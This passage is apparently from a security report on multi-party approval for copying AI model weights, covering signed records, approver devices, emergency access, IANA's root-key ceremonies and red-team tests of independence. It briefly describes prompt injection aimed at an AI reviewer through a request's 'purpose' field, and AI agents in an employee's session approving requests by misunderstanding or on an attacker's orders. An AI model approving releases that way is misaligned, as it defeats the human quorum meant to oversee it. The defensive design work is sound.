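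| Expiry | 6 p.m. tomorrow | Saving approvals for later |

The process then has six steps:

1. The engineer fills in the form, and the approval service sends it to the enforcement point.
2. The enforcement point adds the request number and expiry time, then stores the record. From now on, any change requires a new request.
3. The engineer opens the record on a separate approval device and signs it if it matches what she wanted.
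4. Each approver's device downloads the full record and displays it with its own software. It does not show a page or a summary from the approval service.
5. An approver who agrees unlocks their signing key. The device calculates the hash from the record on its screen and signs the result.
6. The enforcement point calculates the hash of its stored record and checks every signature against it. It then carries out that operation once, exactly as the record describes.

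The device has to calculate the hash itself. If it signs a hash supplied by the approval service, the service can display one record and get a signature on another, as the altered website did at Bybit.

The record should also contain only fixed fields, with no commands or program code. Rivas and colleagues blame part of Bybit's loss on a wallet that could run almost any program, which made its transactions hard to display clearly. Barrett and colleagues recommend something similar for approvals in general, since an approver can be much more confident about a narrow, well-defined action than about a broad permission, such as membership of a group that can reach production systems.

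People cannot check a public key by eye, so the device needs a list that translates keys into names such as "Server 12". Whoever controls the list can make an attacker's machine look legitimate. Changing the list should therefore require the full quorum, and the devices should receive it signed by the approvers. When two technicians install a new server, they can read its key directly from the machine.

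The enforcement point can also apply its own rules. Rivas and colleagues suggest that an internal service that checked transactions against a predefined policy might have prevented the Bybit theft. An AI company could block copying weights to any server outside its approved data centers, even if the request has five valid signatures. An attacker may then try to change the rules first, as Drift's attacker did with its withdrawal limits. Approvers' devices should display rule changes very differently from ordinary requests, for example on a red screen with the old and new rules side by side.

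The approval devices are also part of the verification path. White's *At least $86 million stolen via tampered Ledger hardware wallets* describes thefts from more than 300 hardware wallets that a reseller in Southeast Asia appears to have sold. Researchers who opened some of them found an added chip and antenna that captured the owner's recovery words and sent them to the attacker over a mobile network. If a company buys all its approval devices from one seller, that seller may be able to produce every required approval itself.

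### Copying a model to a new data center

Suppose the laboratory with approvers A to E wants to copy Model M to Server 12 in its new North data center. The laboratory requires three approvals, and the approvers use the separate devices described earlier. An attacker has taken over Server 90, an old machine elsewhere in the company, and wants the model copied there instead.

The attacker could try to change the destination at several points:

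| Where the attacker changes the destination | What happens |
|---|---|
| The engineer's computer | The stored record names Server 90. The engineer sees this on her approval device and refuses to sign. If she overlooks it, the approvers can notice when they call her. |
| The approval service, before it submits the form | The result is the same, because the engineer signs only after the enforcement point has stored the record. |
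| The approval service, when it sends the record to approvers | The approvers see Server 90. Even if they sign, their signatures do not match the stored record, and the enforcement point rejects them. |
| Approver A's phone | The phone displays Server 12 but signs a record for Server 90. The enforcement point rejects the signature and still needs three others. |
| The copying program, after approval | The enforcement point has encrypted the data key for Server 12, so Server 90 receives files that it cannot decrypt. |
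| The enforcement point | The record gives no protection. Only other defenses, such as limits on outgoing data, remain. |

To succeed without taking over the enforcement point, the attacker needs the stored record to name Server 90 while the engineer's device and three approvers' devices display Server 12. Since no device platform serves more than two approvers, the attacker has to compromise at least two platforms. Calling the engineer would not expose this attack, because she would also name Server 12.

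A signature that does not match the record should trigger an investigation. The device calculates the hash automatically, so a typing mistake cannot cause a mismatch. If staff treat a mismatch as a glitch and try again, they give the attacker another chance. After the Bybit theft, Safe appears to have made its service reject any signature that does not match the proposed transaction. At Bybit, such a check might have alerted staff after the first signature, although attackers who controlled the web page could perhaps have bypassed it.

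A waiting period, such as RAND's 24-hour delay, gives the engineer and the other approvers time to look at the record again before the copy starts. The expiry time then has to allow for the wait.

### Approvers who do not read or cannot refuse

An accurate display is useful only if approvers read it. Neither Rivas and colleagues nor Barrett and colleagues measure how often approvers approve requests without reading it. The thefts show that several signers can all miss the same deception, but not how often this happens, because nobody counted the requests that signers examined properly.

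Adding approvers may not help, because people may read less carefully when they expect others to check. Suppose each approver misses a wrong destination 30% of the time, independently of the others. Two approvers would both miss it 9% of the time, and three would all miss it 2.7% of the time. But if each of the three read less carefully and missed it 60% of the time, all three would miss it 21.6% of the time, which is worse than the two careful approvers. Three would do better than those two only if each missed it less than about 45% of the time.

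A company can measure its own approvers by occasionally sending test requests that contain an error, such as an unfamiliar server. The enforcement point must be unable to carry out these requests. If each of five approvers receives one test a month and they catch all 60 in a year, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about 5% of such errors on average. For one approver who catches all 12, the same method only rules out miss rates above about 22%, so a few tests can't prove that an individual is careful, though they can identify a careless one.

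The device can make careless approval harder, for example by asking the approver to choose the destination from several similar names before it shows the one in the record. This takes a few seconds, which is acceptable for a rare operation like copying a full model. For daily research sessions, people would probably learn to answer without thinking, so it is better to reduce the number of requests.

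Repeated notifications create another risk, because an attacker can resend a request until a tired approver accepts it to make the messages stop. In 2022, an attacker sent an Uber contractor repeated login prompts and entered the company's systems after the contractor accepted one. An approval system can limit each requester to one open request and alert the security team when somebody resubmits a refused request. Approvers should also open requests from a list when they have time to read them, and notifications should never contain an "approve" button.

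Pressure from senior staff is harder to fix with software. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers who feel unable to refuse a manager refer the request to a security or investigations team afterwards. They also suggest an independent audit of all approvals of a certain type, or a percentage of them.

For weights, a referral after the event may come too late. A company could add a "hold" button that pauses a request for a day without telling the requester who pressed it. The enforcement point should honor a single hold even if enough other people have approved the request. Someone who misuses the button would delay some legitimate work, but the company can discuss that with them.

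Audits of a small sample work poorly for rare operations. If a company audits 10% of approvals and an approver gives in to pressure five times, there is a 59% chance that the audits miss all five cases. A company that copies its largest model ten times a year can examine every case. Barrett and colleagues want the auditor to understand the work and be objective, which can be hard for a close coworker. They warn that audits too can become rubber stamps if the company's culture does not support them.

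Linking each request to a project or incident number helps with routine checks. Barrett and colleagues recommend that software verify the number, so that a requester cannot type in a random one. The approver can then concentrate on whether the project needs a copy of the weights.

### Whether an AI system can count as an approver

An AI system has some advantages as a reviewer. It can read every field of every request at any hour, and it has no career for a manager to threaten. It could also compare a request with thousands of earlier ones and flag a destination that has never received a model before.

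But an attacker may be able to mislead the AI system with text in the request, such as instructions written for it in the "purpose" field. The system's administrators can also change its instructions or replace the model, so whoever controls their accounts may control its answer. Several AI reviewers based on the same model should count as one at most, because they are likely to make the same mistakes. In experiments by Nogueira and colleagues, programs from a single AI model gained less from voting than programs from different models.

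Existing rules also refer to people, as NIST's definition of dual authorization does. Anthropic describes two-party control over weights as peer review, which suggests that a colleague gives the approval. But its wording is authorization from a "second party", and it uses its Claude models to help review code, so an assessor should confirm that the second party is always a person.

An AI reviewer is safest to use when it can block a request but never counts toward the quorum. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an attacker then still has to deceive or compromise three people and also get past the AI system. If the AI system counted as one of the three, an attacker who could manipulate it would only need to deceive two people. The AI system will sometimes block legitimate requests. A company can let people overrule it, but should require an extra approver when they do.

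AI summaries need the same caution, because one assistant explaining a request to all the approvers is another shared display. Approvers can use it to find questions to ask, but each of them still has to read the original record before signing.

### AI agents in an employee's session

An AI agent working in an employee's browser or on their computer can use sessions the employee has already opened, so an approval service cannot tell the agent's click from the employee's. The agent might approve a request because it misunderstood its task or followed an attacker's instructions.

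The Binance theft is a reason to take such tools seriously. Binance said the attackers used fake job interviews and an internal AI tool (Cabral, 2026, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*). Three outside firms are now reviewing the company's security (Bulusu, 2026, *Binance taps Google’s Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*).

A company can keep agents from approving requests with a few rules:

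- Every agent has its own account, which may file requests but can never be on the approver list.
- The record names both the agent and the employee it works for. That employee counts as the requester and cannot approve the request.
- The enforcement point accepts approvals only from registered approval devices, on which the company does not allow agents.
- Approvers unlock their signing key with a fingerprint or a code that they enter on the device itself, for each request.

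Requiring a touch on an ordinary security key is weaker. An agent cannot press the key, but it can start an approval when the employee expects to touch the key for something else. On a key without a screen, the employee would not see the difference. An agent with access to the keyboard could also record a PIN the employee types on the computer.

Some phones can mirror their screen to a computer and accept clicks from it, so an agent on the computer could operate the phone. The company should turn off mirroring and remote control on every approval device. It should also test the setup by instructing an agent running in an approver's normal session to approve a harmless request by any means it can find.

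## Replacing credentials, handling emergencies and testing independence

In the laboratory described earlier, approvers A and B use iPhones, C and D use Android phones, and E uses a laptop managed by an audit firm. Suppose D's phone breaks a year later and D buys an iPhone. Three approvers now share a platform, so an attacker could use one flaw in it to produce the three approvals that the 3-of-5 rule requires, even though the rule hasn't changed and every approver is still the right person with a valid key.

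Ordinary maintenance can remove independence in many ways. A company might merge two device management systems to save money, or let the main identity provider's administrator cover for the second provider's. One supplier might also buy the other. The company should update its map of shared dependencies whenever it changes an approver, a device or an administrator.

### Changing the approvers and the quorum

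Changing the approver list or replacing an approver's key should require at least as many approvals as releasing the weights. Suppose a release needs three approvals, but one approver and the service desk can together replace a lost key. An attacker who compromises that approver and deceives the service desk can replace two other approvers' keys and then supply all three approvals.

The enforcement point should verify approvals for a change as strictly as those for a release, and approvers should see the change in the same kind of signed record.

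| Change | Who must agree | Further precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolling an approver | k current approvers | Check identity in person, and refuse any device or login that would let one system supply k approvals |
| Replacing a lost or stolen key | k approvers, not counting its owner | Disable the old key at once and register the new one in person |
| Replacing a working key | k approvers | Keep the old key until the new one has worked once |
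| Removing a leaver | One person can suspend; k approvers remove and replace | Suspend on the last working day and cancel unused approvals |
| Raising k | k approvers under the old rule | Check that enough approvers can usually be reached |
| Lowering k | At least one more than the old k | Add a waiting period and an automatic return to the old rule |

Lowering k should require the extra approval because its effects last. If three approvers reduced a 3-of-5 rule to 2-of-5 for a holiday period, two people could from then on release the weights and add new approvers. Increasing n while leaving k unchanged also weakens the rule, but less.

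Giving every approver a spare key makes it less likely that lost keys will leave too few people to approve replacements, as long as the enforcement point counts an approver's two keys as one person.

Suppose 15% of approvers leave each year and the company neither revokes their keys nor replaces them. After two years, there is a 13% chance that at least three of the five will have left. The remaining approvers would then be too few to authorize anything, but the former employees would still have enough valid keys for a quorum.

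A single person should be able to suspend an approver, but an attacker could misuse suspensions to push the company into using emergency access. Suspensions should therefore never make emergency access easier to get, and lifting a suspension should require the full quorum.

### The internet's root key

One of the longest-running public examples of a quorum protects the domain name system, the directory that translates names such as example.org into network addresses. Computers check that nobody has altered the directory's entries by using digital signatures, which ultimately depend on one key, the root key-signing key. An affiliate of ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates internet names, manages this key as part of a set of functions called IANA and holds a ceremony to use it about four times a year.

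According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), using the key takes at least seven people in four roles:

1. A ceremony administrator and an internal witness enter the safe room together.
2. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the hardware security modules (HSMs) and the cards that activate them.
3. Three of seven crypto officers open their own deposit boxes with physical keys, take out their smart cards and activate an HSM.

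The officers come from the wider internet community and must have no affiliation with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root directory. Nobody may hold more than one trusted role, and auditors may not take part in the multi-person controls. Everyone proves their identity in person before receiving a role, and IANA repeats background checks at least every five years.

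IANA designed these combinations so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. At that rate, the chance that three or more of the seven officers are dishonest is 0.38%. The chance that this happens and both pairs of safe controllers also include a dishonest person is about one in 28,000. The design relies on the administrator and witness for the remaining reduction. The calculation assumes that each person's dishonesty is independent of the others', which is more plausible for volunteers from different organizations than for colleagues in one office.

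The replacement rules are at least as strict as the rule for ordinary use. Opening one officer's deposit box requires three officers to be present. Rebuilding the key that protects the backups takes five of seven recovery share holders, who are also outsiders. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) has separate procedures for a box key that is unavailable and for one that someone else may have seen or copied. A company should make the same distinction, because a lost key only needs replacing, but someone may already be using a copied one.

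Credentials that people rarely use can fail without anyone noticing. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires every recovery share holder to prove once a year that they still have their share. Davies explains in *Revised DPS for the Root Zone KSK* that IANA also took up the community representatives' suggestion to use officers' spare cards to switch off the HSM at the end of a ceremony. This confirms that the spare cards still work.

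IANA's policy sets the PIN on every officer's smart card to 11223344 and publishes it, so the PIN does nothing to tie a card to its owner. The system relies instead on the locked boxes, the safes and the people watching, so a shared, published PIN would be unsuitable for approvers who work remotely.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On February 11, 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, California, staff were upgrading the locks when one safe would not open. *Root KSK Management in 2020*, an account by the head of IANA (Davies, 2020), explains that the lock indicated a correct combination but its bolt did not move. At first, staff could not tell whether the controller had made a mistake or the mechanism had broken. Repeated attempts were risky because such locks impose increasingly long waits after errors.

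A locksmith needed about 20 hours over two days to drill into the lock, and the work triggered mechanisms meant to stop burglars. The officers had flights to catch, and if too many left, the ceremony could not go ahead even with the safe open. On February 15, *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) announced that the safe was open and the ceremony could start that night. The ceremony took place four days late.

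No quorum rule could have prevented this, because all the officers who had come to El Segundo needed the same safe. The delay did no harm, mainly because the keys to be signed were for April through June, which left about seven weeks to spare. IANA also had a second facility in Culpeper, Virginia. It always kept the day after a ceremony free as a reserve, and in ten years of ceremonies it had never before needed even that.

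The pandemic was harder to plan for because it kept people from attending. IANA had scheduled its next ceremony for April 23 in Culpeper, with officers coming from around the world. Its facilities could operate with fewer officers in an emergency, but Davies acknowledges that nobody had defined exactly when this should happen. Staff considered drilling open the deposit boxes, as they had done for two officers who resigned. As a last resort, they considered leaving the root directory unsigned.

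IANA moved the ceremony to El Segundo and had four of the seven representatives send their credentials to surrogates in Los Angeles. The surrogates were IANA staff, according to Kühne (2020). Everyone in the room worked for ICANN or its affiliate. The representatives watched over a private video conference and could interrupt, and the public could watch a live stream. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records that the participants signed nine months' worth of keys instead of the usual three, so the next ceremony could wait until early 2021.

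When IANA asked for comments on the idea in March, Myasoedov (2020) objected that using the credentials without their owners "will shatter confidence" in the model. He had a point about independence, because although the ceremony still used enough cards, one organization's staff physically controlled all of them that day, along with the safes and the building. The officers' remaining protection was that they and the public would probably see any misuse.

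IANA had good reasons to accept this. Davies writes that the design mainly guards against undetected access, because IANA can replace the key if it detects an intrusion. An AI developer can't replace stolen weights in the same way, so watching a release on video is a much weaker substitute for controlling it. If the developer's approvers mailed their keys to the head office, the quorum would no longer give them control over access.

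IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) now sets out what to do if officers cannot attend. IANA first tries to reschedule. If there is no time, staff open the boxes with keys that officers have sent by courier in tamper-evident packaging, or drill them open. Staff film the event and sign statements about what they did. IANA later holds another ceremony with the officers present and gives them new box keys.

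This procedure leaves out the officers, so only the staff roles remain. Under IANA's own 5% assumption, the chance of finding a group willing to collude rises by a factor of about 270, and the guaranteed upper limit on that chance rises from one in a million to about one in 3,800. IANA's management must consent to such departures from the normal controls, and the staff must document them.

Exceptions can also last longer than expected. Slides from NOG.FI, a Finnish network operators' group, show that face-to-face ceremonies resumed only in 2022. The pandemic also helped delay replacing the root key. ICANN had planned to change it every three years, but after the first change in 2018, the second came eight years later.

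IANA kept the 3-of-7 and 5-of-7 rules in its October 2025 policy while replacing much of the equipment they apply to. It had abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the HSMs were nearing the end of their life. ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) describes how IANA changed its hardware requirements to allow more suppliers and put new Thales HSMs into service. IANA published the new root key in January 2025 and began signing with it on October 11, 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's statement that the change went as planned, although some systems reported problems. IANA plans to revoke the old key on January 11, 2027. Introducing a new key well before revoking the old one suits planned replacements, but a company that suspects theft has to disable the old key first.

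### Emergency access to model weights

Google's guidance deals mainly with a failure of the authorization system itself, for instance when a bad update makes it refuse everyone. Engineers then need a way around the system to repair it. Barrett and colleagues recommend four safeguards:

- Only the team responsible for keeping the service running should have emergency access.
- Where a company's network normally gives no privileges for being in the office, emergency access should work only from "panic rooms" with extra physical controls.
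- Staff should closely monitor every use.
- The responsible teams should rehearse it regularly.

These rules are sensible for repairing a service, but copying them unchanged could let one on-call engineer release the weights. An AI developer should instead design an emergency route that avoids the broken software and still requires approval from several people. One person acting alone should be able to shut down a server or freeze all releases.

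If the approval service in the five-approver laboratory fails while all the approvers are available, any three of them can go to a guarded room and present their usual keys directly to the HSM. E's employer can send E or refuse, as in any other release.

The laboratory needs a reserve group for times when too few approvers can be reached. It could appoint four other people, two of them from the audit firm, and require three to take part. Their keys stay in sealed bags in different places. The reserve adds risk because it is another way to get the weights. With the 2% yearly chance of compromise used earlier, the added risk is about 0.003 percentage points, not counting risks from anything the four people share, such as the room. Reserve holders should not also be ordinary approvers, and the HSM should not accept two approvals from one group and one from the other.

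The room's door, its telephone and the HSM's administration terminal must all work without the company's identity provider. Otherwise, an attacker who disables the provider can block the emergency route, and one who controls it may be able to open the door. The terminal should also have no network connection.

Entering the room or breaking a seal should alert all the approvers, the security team and the audit firm through a channel that the provider's administrators can't switch off. A waiting period of several hours gives these people time to object. Companies may resist a delay during an outage, but they can usually avoid needing a quick release by approving standby servers in advance, as IANA does when it signs keys weeks before it needs them.

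The company should write down the conditions for using the reserve before an emergency. For example, it might allow use only if fewer than three approvers have answered their phones in 24 hours and the audit firm has independently tried to call them. IANA revised its emergency rules on April 7, 2020, 16 days before it used them. It did so openly and with its board's approval, but a company that rewrites such rules privately during a crisis has little protection against its own executives.

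A rehearsal every three months with a dummy model would show whether the keys work and people remember the procedure. At least once a year, the company should rehearse with the identity provider switched off. Staff may find that the instructions are on a website that needs the usual login, or that the only list of phone numbers is in the staff directory.

After any real use of emergency access, the company should replace the keys involved and examine what happened. Barrett and colleagues describe teams at Google that review the previous week's emergency access together, because teammates can recognize an unusual action. A central team looks for signs of attack across Google. Frequent emergency use often means the normal system lacks something people need, in which case the company should add it.

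Barrett and colleagues also warn that a log showing that someone opened an administrator session reveals little about what they did in it. The emergency route should therefore carry out one fixed, signed request and never give participants a general session on the key store.

### Two investigations of failed separation

After contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million sensitive documents in 2012 and 2013, the US National Security Agency (NSA) began 40 security initiatives. In June 2015, it told Congress that it had completed 34. The US Department of Defense Inspector General then examined seven initiatives on privileged access and reported in August 2016 that the NSA had fully implemented two, partially implemented two and failed to implement three effectively.

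One of the partially implemented initiatives required two people for access to data centers and machine rooms. The auditors found that staff used consistent processes to authorize access. But at three of the four sites they visited, they saw unlocked server racks, and the NSA had no guidance on managing the keys. Anyone allowed into those rooms could touch equipment that should have been locked up.

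The rule therefore had some practical effect, but it was weaker than the NSA's progress reports suggested. Government Executive (2017) listed two-person access among the steps the NSA had implemented, but left out the qualification. The auditors found that the agency had reported initiatives as complete when they were only partly done, and had sometimes written the internal report on an initiative afterwards.

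The NSA's numbers were no more reliable. It had promised to reduce the number of users with special privileges, but did not know how many there had been at the start because it no longer had the spreadsheet in which officials had counted them. After the NSA made users reapply for their privileges, the number kept rising. The agency replied that it had made extensive progress in a short time and that nobody can eliminate every insider risk. The auditors agreed about the risk but did not change their findings.

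The Dutch company DigiNotar failed much more severely. It issued certificates that browsers use to recognize genuine websites. In the summer of 2011, an intruder created at least 531 false certificates, including one for Google that exposed the traffic of about 300,000 users, nearly all in Iran.

The security firm Fox-IT investigated and published an interim report that September. DigiNotar kept its certificate servers in a physically well-protected room, but they all belonged to one Windows domain, a group of computers that share a login system. The servers looked like separate systems and had separate purposes, but one username and a weak password gave access to all of them over the company's network.

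DigiNotar also stored its signing keys in HSMs that employees activated with smart cards. Fox-IT noted in its 2012 final report that the company could produce almost no records of when employees had used the cards. Most of the logs were on the servers the intruder had taken over, and Fox-IT found signs of tampering. DigiNotar went bankrupt the month the interim report appeared.

### Testing independence by attacking it

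An assessor who read only DigiNotar's procedures or the NSA's progress reports could have missed both problems. The most direct test is to try to obtain a release as a malicious administrator of the identity provider. RAND similarly wants testers to examine each security layer as if all the others had failed.

The test should take place in a separate environment, so that a success does not expose the real weights:

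1. **Build the copy.** The company sets up the same approval service, key store, device management and identity provider, with different keys and a file of random numbers instead of weights. Barrett and colleagues likewise advise giving a test environment its own credentials. The assessor compares its settings with those of the real system, because a test of a stricter copy would prove little.
2. **Check the normal route.** Three real approvals must release the file and two must not. Without this check, a broken key store could look like a secure one.
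3. **Hand over the identity provider.** The tester receives full administrative rights and the key that signs tokens. A company that rents its provider cannot get the supplier's real signing key, but it can make the test system trust a simulated provider whose key the tester has.
4. **Attack the approvals.** The tester forges tokens, registers new devices, adds accounts to the approver group and takes over sessions. They also try to switch off the second check or cause an outage that makes the system accept a token alone.
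5. **Attack the surroundings.** The tester tries to log in to every other system as its administrator, including the key store, the cloud account and the software that manages approvers' phones. They also request a replacement key from the service desk and try to start the emergency procedure.
6. **Record the result.** The system fails if it releases the file without three approvals that real approvers gave knowingly. If the tester only manages to block legitimate approvals, the assessor records that separately.

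The approvers should know that tests happen but not when. The tester needs a fixed amount of time, such as two weeks. They should report every approval they obtain, even if there are too few for a release, because an attacker who gets two of three approvals has learned a great deal.

The tester then repeats the exercise for each system on the dependency map:

| The tester controls | A useful attempt | Result the company needs |
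|---|---|---|
| Software that manages one group of phones | Install an app that signs without the approver | At most two approvals |
| The approval service | Show approvers a false destination | The key store rejects the signatures |
| The service desk | Replace three approvers' keys | No new key works without the quorum |
| The key store's administrator account | Change k, the approver list or the permission to decrypt | The HSM refuses without the quorum |
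| The audit firm's systems | Approve as E and request a replacement for D | One approval and no new key |

If the company says that an attacker must compromise two systems, the assessor should also test the most closely related pairs. One successful attack proves that a pair shares a dependency, but a tester who finds none in two weeks may have missed one that a different tester could find next year.

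The assessor also has to find out whether anyone would notice an attack, and should record who received an alarm and how long they took to respond. After each attack, the tester tries to delete or alter its records using only the rights they were given. At least one complete copy of the logs must remain outside the tester's control. IANA copies its ceremony logs onto at least two portable devices and stores one away from the site. A company with daily approvals could send records continuously to a system that only the audit firm administers.

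Other weaknesses appear only in the real system's history. From the past year's logs, the assessor should count:

- **Exceptions:** people, programs or systems that can reach the weights without a quorum, including supposedly temporary ones. Each needs an owner and an expiry date.
- **Emergency uses:** real uses and rehearsals, counted separately. Three real uses against 40 ordinary releases would suggest that staff treat the emergency route as a convenience.
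- **Very fast approvals:** those in which the approver signed within seconds of opening the record. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 15 seconds for a record of 60 words, so a signature after three seconds suggests that the approver did not read it.

Timing of an approval should start when the approver's device displays the record, because the approver may read a request an hour after it arrives. Fast approvals can reveal careless people or automated clicks, but a patient attacker will wait before signing. The assessor should therefore also pick some ordinary approvals and ask the approvers in person whether they remember giving them.

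Finally, the assessor should match every release in the key store's log to signed approvals, and every approver's key to a current employee or outside representative. The comparison has to start from the key store's log because a release that bypassed the approval service will not appear in that service's records.

### Evidence that would satisfy an assessor

- A dependency map dated after the most recent change to the approvers, their devices or the administrators, showing that no single system or person can supply a quorum.
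- The list of keys and quorum rules, exported directly from the enforcement point in the assessor's presence, with an in-person registration record and k approvals for every key added since launch.
- Reports of attacks on the identity provider and every other shared system, written by someone who does not run them, with a repeat test for each repaired flaw.
- A year of release records from storage that the identity provider's administrators cannot change, matched to signed approvals, with counts of exceptions, emergency uses and very fast approvals.
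- The record of an emergency rehearsal within the past three months, and of one within the past year that worked with the identity provider switched off.
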